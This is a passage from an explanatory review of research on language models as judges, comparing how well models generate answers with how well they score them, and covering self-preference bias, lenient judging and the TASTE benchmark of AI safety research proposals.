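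They suggest that the answers in these pairs were too similar to separate or that GPT-4o was guessing. Either way, its verdicts would add noise to the answer key and lower the correlation. But removing these pairs also makes the test easier. An evaluator choosing between several good candidates will face many close pairs, and the 0.971 does not cover them.

Guessing cannot fully explain the removals on AlpacaEval. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p in either order, and the two verdicts are independent, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this limit to identify judges that respond to the order itself. GPT-4o's rate of 58.3% exceeds the limit, which shows that the position of an answer influenced its verdicts.

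Liu and colleagues also used each of the 15 models as the oracle in turn, leaving it out of the rankings because it would agree perfectly with itself. Consistency was generally much lower than with GPT-4o, especially with small oracles such as Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3 70B, consistency was still about 0.9 on Arena-Hard. An oracle that chose at random would give a consistency of about zero, since neither ranking would contain information about quality.

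Even a good oracle can have biases that people don't share. If GPT-4o overvalued long answers, for instance, models with the same bias would write answers that it rated highly and would also match its verdicts when scoring. The two rankings would then agree, but people might disagree with both. Liu and colleagues therefore compared AlignEval with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers.

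AlignEval consists of 2,671 of the Arena-Hard pairs that survived the filtering, with one answer key from GPT-4o and another from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 23 models, its ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.856 with GPT-4o's key and 0.885 with Claude's. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.911, when GPT-4o graded the models' answers directly. When Liu and colleagues averaged AlignEval's ranks with those from IFEval, a benchmark in which programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, the correlation rose to 0.946 with either key, a modest gain over the 0.919 for IFEval alone. They also warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge well, without improving its answers much.

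### The best generator and the best scorer

The table below shows six of the 23 models. The last three columns give Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. HelpSteer3 is a set of answer pairs that human annotators compared, and Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs with a clear human preference.

| Model | Chatbot Arena rank | Win rate under GPT-4o | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agreement with people (HelpSteer3) |
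|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 68.7 | 80.4 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 68.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51 | 63.9 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 27.3 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 23.5 |

With GPT-4o as the oracle, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was the best generator, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best scorer. The best generator and the best scorer also differed under human preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked highest of the 23 models in Chatbot Arena, but Llama 3.1 405B agreed most with the HelpSteer3 annotators, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came fifth.

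Across all 23 models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.89 between win rate under GPT-4o and agreement with GPT-4o. Among the 12 best generators, the correlation is only 0.36, which could be chance with so few models. Most of the overall correlation comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. Few evaluators would consider Llama 3 8B as a judge, so the order among the strong models matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second-best generator under GPT-4o, was only the tenth-best scorer.

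An evaluator who has ranked models only as generators might simply use the best one as the scorer. The cost of that shortcut is

cost = score of the best scorer − score, as a scorer, of the best generator

With GPT-4o as the oracle, choosing the scorer by its rank as a generator loses 80.8 − 80.4 = 0.4 points. With human preferences, it loses 73.1 − 69.5 = 3.6 points. The human figure is rougher, because Chatbot Arena's voters and HelpSteer3's annotators are different people who judged different prompts. Picking one of the 23 models at random would lose 25.8 points on average under GPT-4o and 17.7 on HelpSteer3, so this shortcut is far better than chance. But it is fragile. If the only candidates were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o's win rates would favour Claude by 0.3 points, and choosing Claude would lose 10.8 points.

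### Checking whether the differences are noise

Liu and colleagues do not report confidence intervals for individual models' scores. They checked how the consistency changes when they remove one model at a time, but this does not show how much a model's score depends on the particular pairs in the test.

An evaluator could use the bootstrap, which resamples the pairs, to check whether the difference between two models' kappas shows which is the better scorer. The evaluator draws 2,671 pairs at random from AlignEval, putting each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates both models' kappas on this sample and records the difference. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, either model could be the better scorer.

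Both models need the same draw, because a draw with many hard pairs lowers both scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) shares draws in this way when comparing paired quantities. Many AlignEval instructions have several pairs, so it would be safer to draw all of an instruction's pairs together than to draw pairs individually. Estimating the cost also requires picking the best generator and the best scorer again in every draw. Since the cost can never be negative, its average will be above zero even when two models are equally good. The share of draws in which the same model comes first is easier to interpret. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, the leading model came first in 99.99% of draws on one track but in only 55.67% on another.

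A rough estimate of the noise doesn't require the individual verdicts. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, a difference of 0.4 kappa points is 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, or about five of AlignEval's 2,671 pairs. If Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o gave different verdicts on just 5% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 pairs, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be noise.

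The 3.6-point difference on HelpSteer3 is about 75 of 4,188 pairs. Its standard error is at most about 35 pairs, which it would reach only if Llama and Gemini never erred on the same pair. So Llama 3.1 405B was probably the better scorer of the two on this kind of data. The size of the gap is less certain, because the highest of 23 scores tends to be partly due to chance.

### Self-preference and family preference

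Liu and colleagues noticed that models ranked higher when the oracle was related to them. GPT-4o ranked an earlier version of itself first as a generator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tenth as a scorer with GPT-4o's answer key and first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while the May 2024 GPT-4o fell from second to joint seventh. Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed in the top two with both keys. On HelpSteer3's human labels, GPT-4o was second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eighth. Liu and colleagues suggest using several oracles to reduce the bias.

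This bias may also explain why the best generator and the best scorer differed under GPT-4o. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to the May 2024 GPT-4o. If Gemini was the better generator, it led in both roles, and choosing one model for both would have sacrificed nothing.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, and family preference extends the same tendency to models from the same developer. A judge that often ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, since they may be the best. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge:

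self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model placed its own answers closer to first than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. The average effect was almost the same when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria, and it fell by only 0.09 places when they revealed which model wrote each answer. The effect therefore seems to come more from something in the answers, such as style, than from the models' names.

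Self-preference is not fully comparable across models, because a judge has little room to raise its own answers if other judges already rank them highly. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Opus could move them up by only about one place, and its self-preference of 0.97 was close to that maximum. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compares judges with one another and cannot show which were right.

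Awuni and colleagues tested for family preference alone, using judges from four open-weight families and never showing them their own answers. They found that comparing how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports others mostly measures answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge appeared to favour its own family by 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge did not appear to favour its own at all. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers removed the effect of quality differences. Each family then received between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the others.

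Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not weaken the family effect, though the kappa between the two annotators was only 0.48. Judges also found text from their own family more predictable. When Awuni and colleagues included predictability in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This is consistent with judges preferring familiar text but does not prove it.

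Objective criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own outputs. Pombal and colleagues had models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, at 97%, yet it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The most accurate judge overall can therefore be a poor choice for scoring its own work. On a second benchmark with objective criteria, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias on that benchmark but didn't eliminate it.

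Other results on family preference are mixed. GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families in *Play Favorites* (2025), but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its frontier judges, and *Omni2Web* found no consistent advantage for models from the judge's family. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of mixed-language creative writing, the scores somewhat favoured GPT models relative to three human raters, but excluding the GPT judge's scores for those models left the ranking unchanged.

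Where the bias does occur, it can change the size of a model's lead or reverse two models' ranking. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help that users did not ask for. On its hardest category, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, by 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and by 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. When Sol was the grader, Gemini's score dropped to 52.9% and Sol's to 56.0%, which put Sol ahead. *The LALA Benchmark* notes that differences between the two models' answers could also explain the reversal.

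Self-preference matters less when all the candidates come from one generator, because an error common to every candidate cancels out in selection.

### Results with newer models

Nearly all the models in AlignEval date from 2024 or early 2025. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, tested 26 models, most of them newer, in both roles, using logs from a Chinese AI assistant. As scorers, the models read 2,000 past replies and predicted whether the user had reacted well or badly. As generators, they wrote new replies to 4,900 requests whose original replies had received negative feedback. A reward model trained on user feedback then rated the new replies.

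Claude Opus 4.7 was the best scorer, with 75.3% of its predictions correct, but only the thirteenth-best generator. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best generator, and 70.4% of its predictions were correct. Using it as the scorer instead of Claude Opus 4.7 would lower accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or about 98 fewer correct predictions on the 2,000 replies, which is too large a difference to attribute to sampling noise. GPT-5.2 ranked second as a scorer and twenty-fifth as a generator. Across the 26 models, the published scores give a rank correlation between generating and scoring of about 0.01, compared with 0.97 in the best case for AlignEval.

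The low correlation does not show that the two abilities are no longer related in newer models. Hong and colleagues judged the scorers against real user feedback but the generators against a reward model, which predicted that feedback correctly only 77.2% of the time. The low correlation may partly result from the reward model favouring some developers' style. Within the Gemini family, for example, the better generators were also the better scorers, while the OpenAI models were good scorers but got low ratings from the reward model for their replies.

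A scorer's rank can also depend on which model wrote the test. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations that a language model generates. When GPT-5.5 generated the pairs, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus generated them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times.

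How well a model judges answers also depends on the kind of mistake they contain. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), judges had to recognise answers with deliberately added flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the seven judges in general capability, came last at noticing omissions, and GPT-4o mini, the weakest, tied for first. This result comes from only 50 items, and the judges' scores on them differed by at most 10 points. However, the same pattern had appeared with flawed answers from another generator.

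Agreement with human verdicts may also be too coarse to rank the strongest scorers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tested 19 recent models on data from HelpSteer3 and found that some stronger and weaker models picked the human-preferred answer about equally often. The models differed more in how often their reasons matched those of the human annotators, and even the best model's reasons matched only about 40% of the time. None of these newer tests repeats the AlignEval design, in which one oracle judges the same models as generators and as scorers.

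## Question answering: whether a model that knows the answer can judge one

AlignEval compares chat models with one another, so it can't show whether a single model judges better on the questions it can answer than on those it gets wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 21 tasks. Eleven judge models answered questions and marked other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect.

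Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers were testing different claims:

1. Judging is easier than generating. Testing this means comparing one model's accuracy in the two roles.
2. A model agrees with itself. Testing this means checking whether the model approves its own output, which requires no answer key.
3. Better generators are better judges. Testing this means comparing several models in both roles, or comparing one model's judging on questions it can and can't answer.

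None of these claims implies the others. A model that approves everything it writes agrees with itself perfectly but catches none of its mistakes. Even if every model in a group judges worse than it generates, the best generator could still be the best judge.

### The dispute before 2025

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument that judging is easier than solving. A solver has to find the steps that lead to the conclusion, while a judge only has to check that each step is valid. For facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the two tasks to remembering a name and picking it from a list. But a judge without a source still needs to know the fact.

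*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on 905 trivia questions. The paradox is that a model can answer a question correctly and then misjudge an answer to it. Three models answered the questions and graded one another's answers, along with those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover only questions that the judge had answered correctly.

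| Judge | Accuracy when answering | Average accuracy when judging other models | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 84% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged answers less accurately than they answered the questions themselves, mostly because they did poorly at judging Vicuna's answers, which often continued into new questions. Oh and colleagues expected a judge to be perfectly accurate on questions it had answered correctly. They report 80–90% accuracy on those questions, although their counts give 77–79%.

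GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 judged GPT-4's answers less accurately than a judge that accepts everything would have. Since 88% of the answers were correct, accepting all of them would give an accuracy of 88%, compared with 78% for GPT-3.5 and 79% for PaLM-2.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reported that a model's ability to judge solutions is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problems. They collected GPT-4o's answers to hard questions and built 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A judge had to pick the correct answer consistently when the order was swapped. Four models also attempted the problems themselves.

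| Model | Overall: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging | Maths: solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 63.3% / 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 58.9% / 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 37.5% / 64.3% |

The four models rank in the same order overall at answering as at judging, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. Total scores for the two roles are also similar, but every model was better at solving coding problems than at judging them, while the reverse was true for maths.

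Models that are similarly good at solving problems can differ in how well they grade solutions. In Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), *MR-GSM8K*, DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet came close to GPT-4 at solving school maths problems but scored more than 20 points lower than it at grading solutions.

### Separating knowledge from easy questions

Lin and colleagues used 100 questions for each of 21 tasks: fourteen MMLU-Pro subjects, three sets of maths problems, and four tasks drawn from chat comparisons that people had already judged. In the chat tasks, models answered by choosing the better of two replies. Three mostly weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) answered every question, so each judge had 300 answers to mark per task. The judges included Llama 3.1 405B and several Gemini, Gemma and Mistral models.

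Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge better, although the trend was weaker on three of the chat tasks. Lin and colleagues measured judging with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Judges also scored much higher on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% on those questions and 32.7% on the rest. This gap doesn't by itself show that knowing the answer helps, because a judge that accepted every answer could produce almost the same gap. For example, if the weaker models were right on 80% of the questions Llama answered correctly and 20% of the rest, accepting every answer would give F1 scores of 88.9% and 33.3%.

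An easy question is easy for both the model answering it and the judge, so the judge is more likely to know the answer and the answer it marks is more likely to be correct. A judge inclined to accept answers will therefore do well on easy questions without using what it knows.

Lin and colleagues therefore held the correctness of the judged answer fixed. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers correctly, J be 1 if it marks the other model's answer correctly, and A be 1 if that answer is correct. Each variable is otherwise 0. The partial correlation removes the part of the relation between G and J that a linear relation with A explains:

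r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²)]

Suppose both models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly, only the judge is right on another 20, only the weaker model is right on another 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. The judge then ignores the content of the weaker model's answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. It marks 70% of answers correctly on the questions it answered correctly itself and 50% on the others, so r(G, J) is 0.17. The product of r(G, A), which is 0.22, and r(J, A), which is 0.77, is also 0.17, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be for a judge that doesn't use its knowledge.

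For the 11 judges on three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.46. On the remaining five datasets, 46 of 55 were below 0.3 and none were above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. On MMLU-Pro, where each judge marked 4,200 answers, all 11 correlations were positive, from 0.13 to 0.29. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables also can't reach 1 when their shares of yes differ. If a judge answers 95% of questions correctly but marks only 80% of answers correctly, the ordinary correlation can't exceed 0.46, even if it misjudges the answer to every question it gets wrong. This limit matters most for the maths tasks, where strong judges answered few questions wrong.

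The results for whole models and for single questions are compatible. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and judges 85% of answers correctly, while another answers 50% and judges 60% correctly. The first model is better at both tasks, but each model may still misjudge answers equally often on questions it knows and questions it doesn't. In that case, answering accuracy can help an evaluator choose a judge, but not decide which of that judge's verdicts to trust.

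### Judges that accept too many answers

Lin and colleagues measured the bias towards acceptance by subtracting the share of answers that were correct from the share the judge marked correct. The difference was positive in 86 of the 88 combinations of judge and dataset.

| Dataset | Smallest excess among the 11 judges | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.0 points | 7.0 points |
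| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 11.1 points | 22.1 points |
| MT-Bench Writing (verdicts on chat replies) | 23.0 points | 36.0 points |

The excess of judged accuracy over true accuracy equals the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. If 60% of answers are correct and the judge accepts all of those, an excess of 20 points means that it also accepts half of the wrong ones. A rate estimated from the judge's marks is too high by the full excess, so using Mistral Large 2 as the judge would overstate the weaker models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 22 points. When a judge is used to select an answer, its marks don't help if it gives the right and wrong candidates the same one.

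Leniency also affects graded scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale when the judges saw a single response and no reference answer.

Judges may partly rely on how an answer reads. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of maths solutions tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Simple linguistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% of their choices. Such cues can help a judge identify the better model but are little help in judging a particular answer.

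Some judges also reject correct answers. GPT-4 was about as likely to reject a correct trivia answer as to accept a wrong one. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was among the strongest models at writing proofs and rejecting invalid ones, but it also rejected many valid proofs. Across the models tested, skill at writing proofs had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with skill at rejecting invalid ones, but only 0.21 with a combined score that also rewards accepting valid proofs. Better proof writers tended to be better at catching errors, but they were not reliably better judges overall. These correlations come from only 31 problems.

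### Giving the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues propose a simple remedy called self-reference. The judge first answers the question, and its answer then goes into the judging prompt as a reference. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem before giving a verdict, so self-reference differs in giving the judge a fixed answer to compare against.

The average partial correlation rose by about 0.35, and 22 of the 33 values now exceeded 0.5. Judges also caught more mistakes. On wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly, scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97.

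The higher correlation is partly built into the method. A judge that only compares answers with its own will be right whenever its own answer is right, so its judging accuracy has to follow its answering accuracy. In the example with 100 questions, such a judge would correctly judge all 80 answers to the questions it knows. On the other 20, it would reject all 10 correct answers and accept any wrong answer that repeats its own mistake. If four wrong answers did so, it would judge 86 answers correctly, up from 66.

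The benefit of self-reference therefore depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. Lin and colleagues found that judging got worse on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference improved the overall result only for judges with an answering accuracy above about 50%, and they expect that threshold to vary between datasets. They tested self-reference only on answers from other models. If the same model generates and judges an answer, its reference is likely to contain the same mistake as the candidate answer.

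Giving the judge a correct reference answer from another source avoids this problem but works only for some tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a correct reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of the gain was mechanical, because a correct answer repeated the reference. For summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag more error-free sentences, although the increase was within noise under one of two scoring rules. A judge can mistake a harmless difference from the reference for an error, so the method suits questions with one acceptable answer.

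### When a model judges its own answers

Answering and judging are easier to compare when questions are about a supplied text, because the model doesn't need to recall the facts. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions from a passage and then judge their own answers. Answering was more accurate than self-evaluation on the SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA benchmarks, but not on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

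A model that answers 85% of questions correctly can reach 85% accuracy as its own judge by accepting every answer. If both figures are plain accuracies, a lower self-evaluation score means that the model judged its answers less accurately than it would have by accepting them all. This baseline is lower when a model answers fewer questions correctly, which may partly explain the exception if the models found MuSiQue harder.

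Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and gave the candidate answer very little. Attention is only indirect evidence of what determines a verdict, but this pattern would explain why having the passage did not make judging easier.

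In Bandyopadhyay's experiments, training a model to answer better also didn't make it a better judge. It made the model accept too many answers, and training the model to judge made its answers worse. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise found that training a model to answer didn't improve its judging. But across three models and six benchmarks, training a model only to check its own solutions improved its answers about as much as training it to produce them. How training a model to judge affects its answers therefore seems to depend on the task or the training method.

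### Self-consistency and repeated mistakes

Evaluators without an answer key might instead check whether a model agrees with itself. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this for 10 frontier models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In each of 3,951 trials, a model produced something with a required property and then judged whether its output had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then fail to choose that option when it answers the new question.

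Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the agreement rate for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. Average agreement was 0.89 when models judged their own examples of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged lists of examples they had written. Accuracy on the original benchmark questions did not explain the differences between models.

Models with higher self-consistency repeated more of the mistakes in a physician-confirmed set of medical errors, even after accounting for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of repeating a mistake rose by about 12% for each 0.1 increase in self-consistency. A model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when answering and when judging will write a wrong answer and then approve it.

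The relation held only between models. Within one model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The 440 combinations of model and concept therefore provide much less evidence than 440 independent observations would, because the comparison depends mainly on 10 models. The relation also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

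Acceptance bias could also contribute to the result. In many of the tests, the consistent response is to confirm that the output has the required property, so a model that always answered yes would appear highly self-consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this bias from a stable grasp of a concept.

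## Research proposals: model-written candidates judged by experts and by models

Research proposals have no answer key, so evaluators usually rely on expert judgement, which is a problem if the experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Much of the work, which came from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, went into getting labels that other researchers would agree with.

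### How the researchers judged the proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question and kept the one it rated highest in every group of four. An agent running on the same model picked three of the remaining 20, with human feedback on their variety. The final set had 135 proposals for 45 questions.

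Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Five questions, with 15 proposals in all, took 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion, an average of ten minutes per proposal.

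Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, because two people who have just discussed a proposal tend to agree about it.

### Raising the human ceiling

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. The table shows how agreement on proposals for the same question varied with confidence.

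| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all labels was slightly lower after discussion, perhaps because two pairs can each reach a consensus but disagree with each other. Agreement was clearly above chance only for strong-confidence labels made after discussion, at 68%. That figure comes from just 58 comparisons, 30 of them supplied by one researcher. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 80%, and the rise from 59% before discussion could be noise.

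Averaging two partners' scores from before they talked would take less time than a discussion, but it gave only 57% agreement. Baig and colleagues infer that discussion adds information. The samples are too small for the percentages to establish this, but the transcripts offer some support. Claude Fable 5 classified 129 disagreements by main cause and attributed 17% to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work. A partner can correct such mistakes during discussion, whereas averaging keeps half of the error.

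To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They included pairs from different questions because the scores used a common scale. For those pairs, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so the team limited every proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

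Baig and colleagues also report 83% for the same benchmark, using only the 50 pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. When two proposals answer different questions, often no other researcher scored both. For the 77% estimate, the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checked which proposal had the higher score. This covers 85 of the 92 pairs, and the other seven were ties.

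The 77% is probably a little low, because a strict researcher might give the better proposal a 2 while a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3. But the 50 pairs behind the 83% may also be easier than the rest, which could explain part of the difference.

### What filtering gains and what it removes

Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and two researchers each find it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

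agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% implies that the labels are right about 62% of the time, so a scorer that is always right would match them only 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing. Agreement of 77% implies that the labels are right about 87% of the time, which raises the perfect scorer's lead over guessing to 37 points. Filtering therefore makes good and bad scorers much easier to tell apart. A model could also exceed the human ceiling of 77% without anything being wrong with the benchmark, since a perfect scorer would reach about 87%.

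The filters discard close cases, much as AlignEval discarded pairs on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent judgments. They also discard cases where experts understand a proposal equally well but still disagree. Of the 129 disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A funder choosing among several good proposals would face many such cases.

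One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels that passed the filters and another supplied 27, although other researchers' scores support most of them. Baig and colleagues chose the filters using the same data on which they then measured agreement, so the 77% may be somewhat too high. They also collected judgements on 24 more questions, with a slightly different way of generating proposals and only four of the researchers, but left these questions out of the benchmark because agreement was much lower.

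### How well models predicted the labels

Nineteen models judged the 92 pairs in both orders, with and without the questions that prompted the proposals. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns give their results when they saw the questions.

| Scorer | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
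| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 51% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |

The intervals extend about 10 points either way, so only Fable 5's interval lies entirely above chance on the full set, and only narrowly. Even this result could be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average too. Fable 5's result on pairs from different questions is harder to explain by luck. Its accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose similarly with effort when the model scored proposals one at a time.

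Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so general capability evidently doesn't ensure good scoring. The results don't support a finer ranking. For example, Haiku 4.5 appeared to beat Opus 5, but with the four most frequent proposals removed, it scored 40% and Opus 5 scored 56%. On the 52 pairs that remained, Fable 5 reached 62% and researchers about 70%, a gap small enough to be noise.

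Most models did worst when both proposals answered the same question, which is the comparison a system makes when it generates several proposals and keeps one. Judges were told to assess the research itself, not how well it answered the question. But the models' explanations still relied mainly on the question in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

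The same five models also rated which proposal in each pair was more novel. Those ratings correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51 but hardly at all with the models' own choices, which followed their ratings of importance. The models could thus recognise novelty, which the researchers rewarded, but it had little effect on the models' choices.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than two researchers after a discussion. The 53% for researchers working alone can't be used to compare one researcher with a model, because it covers the unfiltered pairs. Another reader doubted that researchers could form a considered opinion in ten minutes per proposal, or that models could in a short response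 without web search.

### Why TASTE does not rank generators

Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in TASTE, so the benchmark can't show which model writes the best ones. Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare TASTE's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and with proposals Opus 4.6 wrote without the elaborate prompting. Each comparison came out at about 50%, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about 50% of the time, so the results are almost uninformative. In December 2025, the team also entered two proposals from an earlier system in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the judges that a model had written them. One came last and the other came 37th of 74.

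Opus 4.6's score of 45% as a judge doesn't show that it generates better than it scores, because nobody ranked it as a generator. It was also judging a pool from which it had already removed the proposals it considered weak, so the remaining differences were ones it was less likely to detect. It and other models with similar preferences might do better on an unfiltered pool.
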